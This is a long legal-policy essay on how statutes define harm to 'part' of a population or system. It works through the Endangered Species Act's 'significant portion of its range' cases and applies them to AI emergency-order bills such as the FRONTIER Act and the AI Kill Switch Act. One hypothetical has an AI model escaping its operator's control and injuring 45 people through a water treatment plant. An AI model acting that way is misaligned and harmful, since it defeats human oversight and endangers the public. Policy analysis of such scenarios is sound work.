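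The FCC made exceptions for parts of the network that other people depend on. If a switch that routes 911 calls can't process them for 30 minutes, the provider must report the outage, however few people the switch serves. The FCC also gave special treatment to communications serving 806 airports, but not to those serving thousands of small airfields.

### The denominator problem

The choice of denominator usually matters far more than the percentage. Fifty deaths are 10% of a town of 500 people and about 0.00013% of California:

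| Denominator | Population | 50 deaths as a share | Deaths needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| County | 50,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 |
| California | 39 million | 0.00013% | 3.9 million |
| Humanity | 8.2 billion | 0.0000006% | 820 million |

Raising the threshold from 10% to 20% would double the number of deaths needed to meet it, while changing the denominator from the town's population to California's would multiply that number by 78,000.

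When a statute refers only to "a significant part of the population", each side will choose the denominator that suits it. Suppose a faulty model gives the wrong drug doses in a care home and kills 12 of the 60 residents. The state's lawyers will say it killed 20% of the home's residents, while the developer's lawyers will say it killed 0.012% of a city of 100,000. If the state could define the group however it liked, it could always reach 100% by counting only the victims. The best way to prevent this is for the statute to name the denominator.

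A company can still change the denominator when a rule names one. The EU financial rules use the clients of "the affected service", so the share depends on what counts as one service. If 5,000 people use a bank's pension tool and it fails for 600 of them, the share is 12%. If the bank has merged the tool into an app with 2 million users, and the whole app counts as the service, the same failure affects 0.03%.

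The choice of what to count can cause similar problems. The FCC switched from "customers" to "users" partly because "customers" was ambiguous, since one customer can be a company with thousands of phone users. The EU financial rules count a company as one client, but also count any third parties the contract names as beneficiaries.

Towns and counties are reasonable denominators because their boundaries exist before the incident and neither side can easily move them. They work less well when the victims live in many different places. If poison gas on a commuter train killed 45 people from 30 towns, the deaths might not reach 10% of any town's population, and they would also fall short of SB 53's fixed number.

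A rule based only on share, with no minimum number of victims, could also treat an ordinary car crash as a catastrophe in a very small community, since two deaths in a village of 20 are 10% of the population. Legislators could require at least 20 victims as well as the share, but then a hamlet of 15 could be wiped out without meeting the test. To cover that case, they would need a separate provision for the loss of an entire community.

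There is a good argument for treating some small groups as wholes. If 300 people are the last speakers of a language, an accident that kills most of them destroys something that no other community can replace. A threshold set only as a share of a state's population would miss that loss, because 300 people are a tiny share of any state.

The denominator also determines whether a case falls under a clause on harm to a whole system or one on harm to part of a system. A fault that cuts off all the water in a town affects the whole of the town's system but a small part of the state's. A statute with both clauses should therefore use the same denominator in each. Otherwise, people will treat disagreements about the system's boundaries as disagreements about whether the harm affected the whole or a part.

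Some systems have no agreed boundary. Most of Texas has its own power grid, which serves roughly 27 million people. If it failed completely, lawyers could describe the blackout as the loss of an entire grid or as a power cut for about 8% of Americans. The second description would not meet a 10% threshold.

A share of the internet is harder to define, since 10% could mean a tenth of its users, its websites or its traffic, and an attack on one large cloud company might affect these very differently. Shares work well for systems whose operator keeps a list of customers, such as a water supply or a hospital network. For harm to public debate or to trust in elections, nobody can say what the total is, so it is better to describe severity in words.

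### Parts of a population in AI proposals

SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act set no harm threshold as a share of a population or system, and none of their harm thresholds relies on wording such as "significant portion", "substantial part" or "civilian population".

The EU AI Act comes a little closer to a threshold based on share, since a threat to public health in one region could count as a systemic risk. The Code of Practice refers to the manipulation of large populations, which describes size rather than share. A million people would be a large population whether they were most of a small country or a fraction of a big one.

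The definition of "catastrophic incident" is the nearest equivalent in American laws on larger disasters because it can apply to a single area, but it isn't part of an AI law and doesn't include a percentage. This section covers only some of the texts in circulation, and a bill in another state or a draft treaty may well refer to part of a population.

A share-based threshold would be easiest to add to an incident clause, because the affected community is known by then. Suppose a model escapes its operator's control, interferes with a water treatment plant and seriously injures 45 people in a town of 400. The incident falls short of SB 53's 50-person threshold, but it injured more than 11% of the town. Officials could check that percentage in a few minutes using the town's census population.

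In a risk clause, a threshold set as a share of a small community would work much like a fixed number of victims. A developer can't know which town a future attacker will choose, and a model that could help someone injure 50 people could usually help them do it in a town of 500. A clause about risks to 10% of any town with at least 500 residents would therefore be much like a fixed threshold of 50 victims, or ten if the minimum were 100 residents.

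A threshold set as a share of a larger population or system would make more difference to a risk clause. For example, an attack that closed a tenth of a state's hospital beds for a month might cause few traceable deaths and less than $1 billion in property damage, but it could still leave the state unable to treat the victims of the next epidemic or earthquake.

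## Whether a part clause has separate meaning: the Endangered Species Act cases

American judges have had to decide what the part clause of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 adds to the whole clause in cases about lizards, sage grouse and bats. They have ruled more than once that the government defined "significant" so strictly that the part clause had no effect.

Under the act, an endangered species is one "in danger of extinction throughout all or a significant portion of its range". A threatened species is one "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future", and the same range phrase follows. A species can therefore qualify in four ways:

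- It is endangered throughout its range.
- It is endangered in a significant portion of its range.
- It is threatened throughout its range.
- It is threatened in a significant portion of its range.

The act doesn't define "significant" or "range". Endangered species get stronger protection than threatened ones, so the part clause can matter even for a species that the government would otherwise protect as threatened.

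### Why Congress added the part clause

Two earlier laws, from 1966 and 1969, applied only when the survival of the whole species was at risk. Under the 1969 law, a species was endangered only if it faced "worldwide extinction". A bear that had almost disappeared from the United States wouldn't have qualified if it was still common in Canada. Judge Berzon, writing for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *Defenders of Wildlife v. Norton* (2001), noted that the House committee called the new definition "a significant shift" in its report on the 1973 bill.

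Senators often cited the American alligator. In 1973 it was close to extinction in Florida but so common in Louisiana that people had to hunt it to control its numbers. Senator Tunney of California complained that the existing law required a single listing for the whole species, even in places where its population was booming. Under the new bill, he said, the government could protect an animal in the states where it was scarce and let the states where it was plentiful manage it.

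In *Deciphering the ESA's Enigmatic SPR Phrase*, Judkins traces the phrase "significant portion of its range" to a bill that the Interior Department drafted in 1972. That bill didn't define "species", and the department said the phrase would let it list a separate population even if biologists didn't recognize it as a subspecies. Congress then wrote a definition of "species" that covered such populations, but kept the range phrase and moved it without explaining why.

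The part clause may therefore be partly a leftover, which is a reason for caution about giving it separate meaning. Legislatures do repeat themselves, as Leib and Brudney argue in their critique of the rule against surplusage. But the House report and Tunney's speech both describe a change that Congress wanted, so a court would need a good reason to give the clause no effect.

### The case for a biological test

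The Fish and Wildlife Service and, for most marine species, the National Marine Fisheries Service apply the act. They have usually wanted to judge a portion by what it contributes to the species' survival instead of by its size.

Suppose a turtle feeds along 1,000 miles of coast but lays all its eggs on one beach. The turtle will die out without that beach, but a test based on area could miss it because it is a tiny share of the range. Such a test could also require the government to list an animal that has lost half its former territory but is thriving in the rest, which would restrict farmers and builders for little benefit. The government made both points in the lizard case, and Berzon called them a "compelling" argument against a purely quantitative test, though she rejected the government's own reading.

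The agencies set out the biology in more detail in the Federal Register's *Final Policy on Interpretation of the Phrase "Significant Portion of Its Range"* (2014). They proposed to look at three things:

- **Resiliency.** The remaining animals might be too few to survive a run of bad years.
- **Redundancy.** If only one population is left, a single fire or flood could kill it.
- **Representation.** The portion might hold genetic variety that the species needs to adapt to a changing environment.

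A portion of a species' range can also matter because it connects other portions. If animals can no longer cross the middle of their range, the populations at either end become isolated.

The agencies also had a reason to set a high threshold for "significant." They had concluded that once a species is in danger in a significant portion of its range, the act protects every member of it, wherever it lives. Almost every portion contributes something to survival, so a low threshold would bring restrictions across the whole range because of danger in a minor part of it. It would also take money from species in greater danger.

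This argument is sensible, but it creates the main difficulty in these cases. The more a species depends on a portion, the harder it is to describe a danger to the portion that isn't also a danger to the species.

### The flat-tailed horned lizard

The flat-tailed horned lizard lives in the deserts of southern California, Arizona and northwestern Mexico. Farms, towns and the filling of the Salton Sea had destroyed about 34% of its historic range. The government proposed listing it as threatened in 1993, then withdrew the proposal in 1997, partly because public land had plenty of habitat. It didn't consider whether the private land, where the lizard was losing habitat, was a significant portion of the range.

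When environmental groups sued, the government's lawyers offered a reading of the part clause. They said a species met it by facing threats in enough key portions of its range to put the entire species in danger, either now or within the foreseeable future. Berzon rejected this reading in four steps:

1. On the government's reading, a species is in danger in a significant portion only if it is in danger everywhere.
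2. The act already protects a species that is in danger throughout all of its range.
3. Every species that met the part clause would therefore meet the whole clause too, and the part clause would be superfluous.
4. That breaks the rule against surplusage, so the reading is unacceptable.

The government replied that the part clause served a separate purpose, which was to protect species early, before they faced imminent extinction. Berzon answered that Congress had created the "threatened" category for exactly that purpose. The government's reading would therefore still make the part clause redundant.

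Berzon also found the environmental groups' approach unsatisfactory. They argued that the lizard stood to lose 82% of its habitat, which they considered a substantial portion. She pointed out that a species with an enormous range can lose much of it and stay healthy, while one with a tiny range may be in trouble after losing very little. If Congress had wanted a fixed percentage, it could have written one. Without one, the groups' test started to resemble the government's, because the obvious way to decide how much loss is too much is to ask whether the species would survive it.

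Berzon's own test was whether a species can no longer survive in "major geographical areas" that used to support it. This gives the part clause a separate meaning, since alligators could disappear from Florida and still be safe in Louisiana. But "major" is about as vague as "significant", and the test concerns places a species has already lost, although the statute refers to a species that "is in danger". Berzon left the government wide discretion to decide which areas were significant, as long as it explained its choice.

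The lizard gained little from the ruling. In 2006 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gave the explanation the court had asked for and concluded that the lost habitat was not a significant portion of the range. In 2011 it again withdrew the 1993 proposal, saying that the threats were less serious than it had once believed. A part clause with separate meaning requires an agency to consider the part, but the agency can still decide that the part isn't significant or isn't in danger.

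### The 2014 definition

Other courts also rejected the government's reading in the years after the lizard case. The Interior Department disowned it in a 2007 legal opinion, which it later withdrew as well. The 2014 policy was the agencies' next full attempt. Under it, a portion of the range was significant if it met two conditions:

- The species was not currently endangered or threatened throughout all of its range.
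- The species would be endangered or threatened throughout all of its range if it lost every member in that portion.

If a portion passed, the agencies would ask whether the species was endangered or threatened there. If it was, they would list the entire species.

The agencies accepted that the part clause needed an effect of its own, and they thought this definition gave it one. In the lizard case, the government's lawyers had asked whether danger in the portion *already* put the whole species in danger. Under the new policy, the agencies asked what would happen if the portion were gone. Losing it could be disastrous for the species even if the species as a whole was not yet in danger, because the animals there were still alive.

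In the Federal Register, the agencies illustrated the difference with a species that has two main populations. One faces only moderate threats but lives in such a small area that a single chance event could wipe it out. The other faces severe threats. While both exist, the species is reasonably safe, because the same event is unlikely to hit both and animals from one can help the other recover. If the severely threatened population disappeared, a single event, such as a flood, could make the species extinct. The agencies said they would list this species under the part clause, but the reading in the lizard case would have left it unprotected.

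The final policy set a lower bar than the agencies' 2011 draft, which treated a portion as significant only if losing it would leave the species *endangered*. The final version added "or likely to become so in the foreseeable future", so a loss that would leave the species threatened was enough. The agencies said this would distinguish their test more clearly from the one the Ninth Circuit had rejected, though they still expected to list few species under the part clause.

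The agencies also added the condition that the species must not already be endangered or threatened throughout its range. Under the draft, a species could have been threatened throughout its range and endangered in a significant portion of it. Commenters found that confusing, and the agencies wanted to avoid checking portions when they were going to list the species anyway. They also noted that Congress had put "all" before "a significant portion", which they took as a sign that they should assess the whole range first.

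### Why two courts found a collapse

In 2017, in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Jewell*, Judge Marquez of the federal court in Arizona concluded that the new definition would never apply to anything. This was because, to list a species under the part clause, the agencies had to find both that the species as a whole was neither endangered nor threatened but would become endangered or threatened if it lost the portion, and that it was already endangered or threatened in that portion.

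Marquez thought the findings contradicted each other. If the whole species depends on a portion, a species that is endangered or threatened there must also be endangered or threatened overall. But the policy said that no portion could be significant if the species was already endangered or threatened overall. A portion vital enough to count would therefore stop counting once the species was endangered or threatened there. Judkins quotes her conclusion that the policy "impermissibly" conflicted with the rule against surplusage.

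The agencies replied with a real example, the African coelacanth, which they had listed on the basis of a significant portion. Marquez found that they hadn't used their own definition, which required that losing the portion would leave the fish endangered or threatened. They had asked only whether the loss would *significantly increase* its risk of extinction, which is easier to show. The example suggested that a part clause could have separate meaning under an easier test, but it didn't show that the clause had separate meaning under the policy's test.

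A federal court in California agreed with Marquez in 2018, in *Desert Survivors v. Department of the Interior*. The case concerned sage grouse on the border of California and Nevada, a population that had lost about half its historical habitat in 150 years. The Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to list the birds as threatened in 2013 but withdrew the proposal in 2015, finding, among other things, that no portion of their range was significant.

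The court found the agencies' example of a species with two populations unconvincing. Under the old reading, officials would look at the threats to both populations and decide whether the species was in danger. Under the new one, they would imagine the worse-off population gone and look at the other. The court said the agencies hadn't adequately explained why the two methods would give different answers.

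This time the agencies' real example was the giant manta ray. They had proposed to list it because of its decline in the Indian and Pacific oceans, and said they had too little information from the Atlantic to judge the species as a whole. The court answered that with better information the agencies would probably have found the ray threatened everywhere, so the example didn't show that the part clause covered any species that the whole clause did not.

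That answer is right about the policy, which allowed a listing under the part clause only if the agencies found that the species was *not* threatened throughout its range. They had never made that finding. But the answer understates the practical value of a part clause, which lets an agency with good evidence about two oceans and almost none about a third act without waiting for a complete survey. The clause has this value even if a perfect survey would always have led to the same listing.

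The California court did accept the agencies' definition of "range" as reasonable. They had defined it as the area where a species lives now, while Berzon's test in the lizard case had looked at areas where the species used to live. Under the agencies' definition, an animal that has disappeared from 70% of its historical range but is secure in the other 30% is not endangered in any portion of its range, because the lost 70% no longer counts as part of it. The agencies said they would still consider how the earlier losses affected the surviving animals.

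The two courts' remedies may have differed in scope. Judkins reports that the Arizona court threw out the entire policy, while the California court threw out only the definition of "significant" but did so nationwide. According to a later ruling, courts had struck down parts of the policy both with and without geographical limits.

### Testing the collapse argument with numbers

Marquez's argument depends on how risks combine, not on logic alone. Suppose a species is "in danger" if it has at least a 50% chance of extinction, and the same threshold applies to the loss of a portion of its range. One portion has a 60% chance of being lost. If that portion is lost, the species has a 60% chance of extinction. If it isn't, the chance is 2%.

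The chance that the whole species dies out is

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.4 × 0.02) = 0.368, or 36.8%.

| Question | Chance | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the species in danger in the portion? | 60% | Yes |
| Would the whole species be in danger without the portion? | 60% | Yes |
| Is the whole species in danger now? | 36.8% | No |

The species is endangered in a portion of its range that it depends on, but not throughout its range. As with the town's pumping station, the whole is lost only if two things go wrong. The part clause is therefore not redundant in the definition of an endangered species.

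But this doesn't refute Marquez, because she said only that the species would be endangered *or threatened* overall. A threatened species is one likely to become endangered within the foreseeable future. In the example, the species has a 60% chance of losing the portion, and it would then have a 60% chance of extinction, which would make it endangered. If the loss would come within the foreseeable future, and "likely" means more than 50%, the species is already threatened throughout its range. Under the 2014 policy, the portion would then not count as significant, as she said.

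Marquez's conclusion depends on "in danger" meaning a high probability. Suppose instead that a 20% chance is enough, and that the portion has a 30% chance of being lost. Suppose also that the species has a 30% chance of extinction if the portion is lost and a 2% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of extinction is 10.4%, so the species isn't endangered as a whole. It isn't threatened as a whole either, because its chance of becoming endangered is only 30%, which isn't "likely". But it is in danger in the portion, and it would be in danger everywhere if the portion were lost. All three findings that Marquez thought incompatible are therefore true.

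So Marquez's claim that they could *never* be true together was too strong. Neither she nor the California court used probabilities. She treated threats to a vital portion as threats that officials must "impute" to the whole species, almost as if the whole species were in as much danger as the portion. The California court's complaint that the agencies hadn't explained themselves is easier to defend. The agencies described two populations without saying how likely either was to disappear, or what level of risk they regarded as danger. Whether the species in their example is already threatened depends on those figures.

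The Fish and Wildlife Service has interpreted "in danger of extinction" as "on the brink of extinction in the wild". This suggests a high percentage, though not a specific one, and the higher the percentage, the stronger Marquez's argument is.

The government's reading in the lizard case fails whatever probabilities are chosen. It made danger to the entire species part of the test for a significant portion, so no species could meet the part clause alone. Berzon's surplusage argument is therefore the strongest of the three.

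### The queen conch

The rulings also affected decisions about other species. In *Friends of Animals v. Ross* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed the National Marine Fisheries Service's 2014 refusal to list the queen conch, a large Caribbean sea snail. The Service had refused partly because no portion of the conch's range met the new definition of "significant".

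By the time of the hearing, the California court had struck down that definition nationwide. The Fisheries Service admitted the error but called it harmless. It pointed to one sentence in its decision, where it had said there was no portion whose loss would severely affect the growth, reproduction or survival of the species as a whole. It argued that this sentence applied a separate and more general test of significance.

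The judge didn't believe the sentence was a separate test. It sat among three others that plainly applied the 2014 definition, and the Fisheries Service had described it in an earlier brief as what the policy required. The court threw out the refusal to list the conch and told the agency to decide again.

The ruling adds little support to the collapse argument, because the judge relied on the California decision and didn't reconsider whether the definition was redundant. It does show that one faulty word in a definition can force an agency to reopen a decision. The agency had already spent more than two years on the conch and had used a panel of experts to score each threat.

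### The northern long-eared bat

In the first invented example, the species is threatened throughout its range and endangered in a portion that it depends on. Under the 2014 policy, the agencies would list it as threatened without checking whether it was endangered in that portion. In *Center for Biological Diversity v. Everson* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia considered whether the agencies were allowed to skip that step.

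The northern long-eared bat lives in 37 American states and much of Canada. White-nose syndrome, a fungal disease with no cure, had reduced its numbers by an estimated 96% in the northeastern part of its range. The disease had reached about 60% of the bat's US range, and the Fish and Wildlife Service expected it to reach the rest within 8 to 13 years. The Service proposed listing the bat as endangered in 2013 but listed it as threatened in 2015. Because it had found the bat threatened throughout its range, it did not assess whether the bat was endangered in the northeast or any other significant portion.

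The bat's legal protection depends on whether it is listed as endangered or threatened. The act bans people from killing, harming or capturing an endangered animal. For a threatened one, the government issues whatever rules it considers necessary.

The court held that the Service had to consider whether a species threatened throughout its range was endangered in a significant portion of it. Under the act, any species in danger of extinction in a significant portion of its range is endangered, with no exception for one that is also threatened everywhere. The environmental groups weren't challenging the definition of "significant", which was no longer in effect, so the court didn't need to decide what the word meant.

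The agencies argued that, under their rule, each of the four ways of qualifying still covered some cases that the others did not. The court replied that the rule still made one of them, being endangered in a significant portion of a species' range, superfluous for every species threatened throughout its range.

If a species that is endangered in a vital portion is always at least threatened overall, as Marquez argues and as in the first example, then the rule that the court struck down in the bat case made the part clause superfluous. The agencies would always stop before they reached the portion, so they would never list any species as endangered under the clause. "Superfluous" would be an exaggeration if the rule only reduced the number of cases, since the clause would still apply to some species. Without the rule, the overlap would be only partial.

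The agencies also repeated their argument that Congress had put "all" first, but cited no rule of interpretation that gave word order such importance. They said it made no sense for a species to be both endangered and threatened. The court thought Congress had intended that, and quoted Senator Tunney's remark that an animal might be endangered in most states but overpopulated in some.

This answer has a weakness because Tunney was describing different labels in different places, while the agencies had concluded that a listing must cover the whole species. A better answer is that both descriptions can be true of a species that receives only one label. If the species qualifies as endangered, the Service can list it as endangered, even if it also qualifies as threatened.

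The agencies' most practical argument was about their workload. The court replied that a limited budget doesn't excuse an agency from a duty that Congress has imposed. It also accepted that the duty was smaller than the agencies feared. They have to check portions only when a portion could move the species from threatened to endangered, so they can skip the check once they find that a species is endangered throughout its range.

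The agencies had also pointed out in the policy that they could give a threatened species the full protection of an endangered one if they thought it necessary. But this replaces a protection that the act guarantees with one that officials may choose to give.

The ruling also illustrates the denominator problem. One of the Service's reasons for choosing "threatened" was that the disease hadn't reached about 40% of the range, where the bat seemed stable. But the bat had always been uncommon or rare in much of that area, so that 40% of the range held far less than 40% of the bats. The court found that the Service hadn't explained why the area mattered more than the number of animals in it. This was a separate reason for rejecting the decision, and it didn't depend on the act's part clause.

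In the order accompanying his opinion in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Everson* (2020), Judge Sullivan struck down the rule against checking portions of a species' range. He left the bat on the threatened list while the Service reconsidered, so it kept its existing protection.

### The sage grouse again

After losing in court in 2018, the Fish and Wildlife Service reconsidered the sage grouse and in 2020 again decided not to list it. In May 2022 the federal court in California threw out that decision too. According to ELR's *Desert Survivors v. United States Department of the Interior* (2022), a summary in an environmental law journal, the environmental groups had again challenged the Service's finding that the population was stable, its reliance on conservation measures and its conclusion about the range phrase.

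Nine years after the Service first proposed to list the sage grouse, it still had no valid decision on whether the grouse were threatened. The agencies have changed their reading of "significant portion of its range" so often that anyone who needs the current law should check for rules and rulings after May 2022.

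## What the law should cover when only a part is affected

Suppose Florida is a significant portion of the American alligator's range and the alligators there are in danger of extinction. The Endangered Species Act then applies, but it isn't obvious whether the Act should also protect the alligators in Louisiana, where the species is thriving.

A statute with a part clause needs to specify both what triggers the law and what the law then covers. Drafters can easily write the first rule and forget the second. Suppose a law lets a mayor order people to boil their water when "a significant part of the town's water supply" is contaminated. If bacteria get into the pipes on the east side of town, the mayor might be able to issue the order, but it might be unclear whether the order covers the west side too.

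### Protecting only the part

David Bernhardt, the Interior Department's Solicitor (its chief lawyer), gave the narrower answer in opinion M-37013, the U.S. Department of the Interior's *The Meaning of "In Danger of Extinction"* (2007). He accepted the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the lizard case that the part clause was a separate way to qualify for protection. He also concluded that a portion could be significant even if threats there didn't endanger the entire species, but that the act would then protect only the animals in that portion.

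In Bernhardt's example, the government would list the American alligator and specify Florida as the place where it was endangered. The act would then ban killing alligators in Florida but not in Louisiana. A federal agency planning to drain a swamp would have to consult the Fish and Wildlife Service only if the work might affect Florida's alligators.

His best textual evidence was the rule on publishing the list of protected species, which requires the government to specify "over what portion of its range" each species is endangered. If a listing always covered the entire range, Congress would have had little reason to require that detail.

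The department had argued the opposite in a 2005 New Mexico case. Its lawyers said the act allowed it to list only a "species", and that the members of a species in one portion of its range were less than a species. Bernhardt answered that this argument was circular. The act's main protections apply to an "endangered species", and the act's definition of that term includes the part clause.

He also relied on what officials told Congress. In 1972 Senator Spong said he understood that a species could be endangered in part of its range and not in others. An Interior official agreed, and hoped that selective protection would encourage the authorities responsible for wildlife to do their jobs. The government listed some species this way until 1978. It protected the grizzly bear only in the 48 contiguous states, for example, and listed gray wolves as endangered in some states and threatened in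 others. Bernhardt conceded that the government didn't explain the legal basis in those decisions.

The practical argument is that a state protecting its animals should keep control of them. The act requires officials to take state conservation programs into account when they decide whether to list a species. A state has less reason to pay for a good program if a neighbor's poor program can bring federal restrictions on both states.

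Environmental groups objected that animals don't live within state lines. Under Bernhardt's opinion, the Preble's meadow jumping mouse lost its protection in Wyoming. In Defenders of Wildlife's *Wyoming's Preble's meadow jumping mouse may regain protection*, a campaigner at another group blames the loss entirely on his reading. A part clause can therefore reduce protection as well as extend it, because officials can use it to remove protection from the rest of a species.

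### Listing the whole species or none of it

People had exterminated the gray wolf in Montana, Idaho and Wyoming by the 1930s. The Fish and Wildlife Service released Canadian wolves in the region in 1995 and 1996, and by the end of 2007 the population had met the target of 300 wolves and 30 breeding pairs for eight years in a row. The Service wanted to hand management of the wolves to the states, but it considered Wyoming's laws inadequate. Its 2009 rule therefore kept federal protection for the wolves in Wyoming and removed it for the rest of the population.

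Judge Donald Molloy struck down the rule in the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Defenders of Wildlife v. Salazar* (2010). Nobody disputed that Wyoming was a significant portion of the population's range. Molloy ruled that the government still had to list the entire population or none of it, for these reasons:

- The range phrase describes *when* a species is endangered, not *where*. An endangered species is "any species which" is in danger in a significant portion of its range, so the label belongs to the species.
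- "Species" should mean the same thing throughout the definition. To protect only Wyoming's wolves, the Service had to read "any species" as "any members of the species".
- Officials publish the list only after deciding that a species is endangered, so the publishing rule can't change what they have decided. The entry for range also has another use, which is to identify the population on the list.

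The first reason is strong because Molloy's is the more natural reading of the definition. The second is weaker than it looks, because Molloy accepted in a footnote that the ban on killing an endangered species must cover a single animal, so "species" can't always mean the entire group. The third gives the words "what portion" much less effect than Bernhardt's reading does.

The government also invoked the rule against surplusage. It argued that if danger in a significant portion of its range is enough to protect an entire species, officials never need to ask whether the species is in danger throughout *all* of its range, so the "all" clause is redundant. Molloy replied that Congress wanted to cover both worldwide extinction and something less.

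The government was right that the clause about the whole adds nothing if both clauses have the same consequence. This is the more excusable kind of redundancy, as in the water-supply statute. Bernhardt's approach avoids it because danger to a part brings protection for that part, while danger to the whole brings protection everywhere.

The same dispute arose over the Gunnison's prairie dog. In 2008 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service found that the species wasn't endangered or threatened throughout its range, but that it qualified for listing in the northeastern portion, which covers the mountains of Colorado and northern New Mexico. The Mountain States Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, notes that the Service relied heavily on the 2007 opinion to exclude prairie dogs elsewhere from the listing. In September 2010, in *WildEarth Guardians v. Salazar*, Judge Frederick Martone of the U.S. District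 Court for the District of Arizona ruled against the government and, according to ELR's summary of the case, sent the finding back to the Service.

WildEarth Guardians, which had brought the case, argued that the government now had to list the prairie dog everywhere. Instead, the Service decided in November 2013 not to list it at all, as it announced in the Federal Register (2013). That decision may have had good biological reasons. But when the law allows only a full listing or none, a group that successfully challenges a partial listing can end up with no listing.

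The wolf ruling also affected the wolves only briefly, because in 2011 Congress ordered the government to reissue the 2009 rule. Congress did not change the definition that Molloy had interpreted.

### How wide protection led to a strict test

In the U.S. Department of the Interior's *Withdrawal of M-37013* (2011), a new Solicitor withdrew Bernhardt's opinion on 4 May 2011, citing the wolf ruling. The agencies published a draft policy on the range phrase that December and made it final in 2014. They now accepted that danger in a significant portion of a species' range brings protection for the entire species.

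This made the definition of "significant" far more important. Suppose a fish lives in ten river valleys and is dying out in one of them, and protecting it costs farmers $2 million a year per valley. Listing the fish only in that valley would cost $2 million a year, while listing the whole species would cost $20 million, of which farmers in valleys where the fish is doing well would pay $18 million.

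The act requires officials to decide solely on scientific and commercial data, so they can't use that cost as a reason not to list the fish. But they can adopt a definition of "significant" that few portions will meet.

The department's position on what a listing covers has changed along with its test for a significant portion:

| Period | When a portion is significant | What a listing covers |
|---|---|---|
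| About 2000 to 2007 | Threats there endanger the whole species | The whole species |
| 2007 to 2011 | Officials have wide discretion, but can't require danger to the whole species | Only the portion |
| From 2014, until courts rejected the test | Losing it would leave the whole species endangered or threatened | The whole species |

Three periods are too few to prove that wide coverage causes a strict test, and the agencies also had biological reasons for one. But they cited the breadth of the restrictions as a reason for the 2014 threshold, which two courts found left the part clause with no effect. A rule about consequences can therefore help leave a part clause with no effect, even if the clause itself looks sound.

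### Turning a part into a whole

The act has another way to protect only some members of a species. Its definition of "species" includes any "distinct population segment" of a vertebrate that interbreeds when mature. If Florida's alligators qualified as one, the government could list them as a species in their own right without listing the alligators in Louisiana.

The Service did something like this for wolves in 1978. It treated Minnesota's wolves as one "species" and other wolves in the contiguous states and Mexico as another. It then reclassified Minnesota's wolves as threatened and kept the others listed as endangered.

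Congress considered removing populations from the definition that year. Representative Dingell objected that the government would then have to list bald eagles in Alaska, where they were abundant, because they were in trouble elsewhere. Congress kept populations but limited the provision to vertebrates, so the government can't list a population of a plant or an insect. Auditors later worried that the Service could list the animals in a single city park, and Congress told it to list populations sparingly.

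Officials still have to draw a boundary. The wolf population covered all of Montana, Idaho and Wyoming and parts of three other states. According to the government's *Gray Wolf Recovery and Delisting* (2011), its edges in Oregon and Washington ran along the centerlines of highways. Highways aren't obviously better boundaries than state lines, but officials have to choose the boundaries before asking whether the population is endangered, and Molloy's ruling prevents them from dividing the population again afterwards.

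Molloy thought that partial listings would make distinct population segments redundant, since the Service could protect any portion it liked. Bernhardt had already argued that the two were separate tools that sometimes overlapped. Bernhardt was probably right, because a small, isolated population can be distinct without occupying a significant portion of the species' range.

Molloy had a better argument about plants and insects. Congress chose not to let the government list their populations separately, and a partial listing would get around that choice. But his reading oddly requires the government to list a plant everywhere it grows, even if the plant is in danger in only one significant portion of its range, because there is no smaller unit to list.

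Molloy noted that the act lets the Service write different rules for different groups within a threatened population, but not within an endangered one.

### The same choice for AI

Suppose schools, banks and a chain of clinics in Ohio all use the same AI model. In the clinics it recommends the wrong doses, and 12 patients die. An order could cover the clinics' use of the model, every use of the model, or every model the developer makes.

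The comparison with wildlife has a limit. A drought in Florida doesn't hurt alligators in Louisiana, but every copy of a model has the same weights. If the fault is in the weights, the deaths in Ohio are evidence of danger in Texas. The place where the harm happened is therefore a poor guide to what an order should cover, and the cause is a better one:

- If the clinics' own software confused milligrams with micrograms, an order needs to cover only that deployment.
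- If the model gives wrong doses to anyone who asks, the order should cover medical use everywhere, though schools could probably keep using it to teach French.
- If the developer skipped safety tests on all its models, there is a good case for an order that covers the developer.

In the first few days, nobody may know which of these is true. It is then safer for officials to issue a broad order and narrow it as they learn more, because a narrow order could leave other patients exposed. However, a broad order also takes the model away from clinics that depend on it for other work.

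Duties to publish and report can apply to the developer even when the harm is local, because the developer usually has the information and one more report takes little work. The case for limiting a law to the affected part is strongest for orders that take a product away from people.

### What two federal bills would let an order cover

The FRONTIER Act, a draft from the US House of Representatives, lets an emergency order cover "the whole or any part" of a model's development, deployment or internal use, and mentions particular people, purposes and channels of access. If the danger came from people who connected their own software to a model to build cyber weapons, the Secretary of Commerce could close that channel and leave the ordinary chatbot running. The list doesn't mention regions, but "any part" is broad enough to include one.

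The Secretary must rescind any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk, although the bill doesn't expressly require the order to be as narrow as possible when it is issued. A developer can apply for a rescission, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer. A developer whose model is dangerous in only one use would therefore have a good argument for having its other uses restored within weeks.

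An order must name the models it applies to, so it doesn't automatically stop everything a developer makes. Unless it says otherwise, it also covers later models trained in substantial part on a named model's outputs. This prevents a company from using a suspended model to train its replacement.

An order binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. If the developer has already published the weights, the order doesn't seem to bind a stranger who runs a copy independently. An order written to cover the whole model may then apply to only some of its copies.

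The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It covers incidents such as a loss of control, or unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage. The sponsors' announcement, the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes orders against systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the bill requires the Secretary to determine that an incident has already occurred.

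The Secretary could then order action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill's options fit the possible causes in the clinic example well. The Secretary could order the company to suspend the clinics' account, suspend a "use pattern" such as questions about doses, or shut the model down.

The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system, or a product that incorporates one, and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If a large medical software company ran the clinics' system, the Secretary could send the order to that company without affecting the developer's other customers. If a small company ran it, the Secretary would have to act through the developer.

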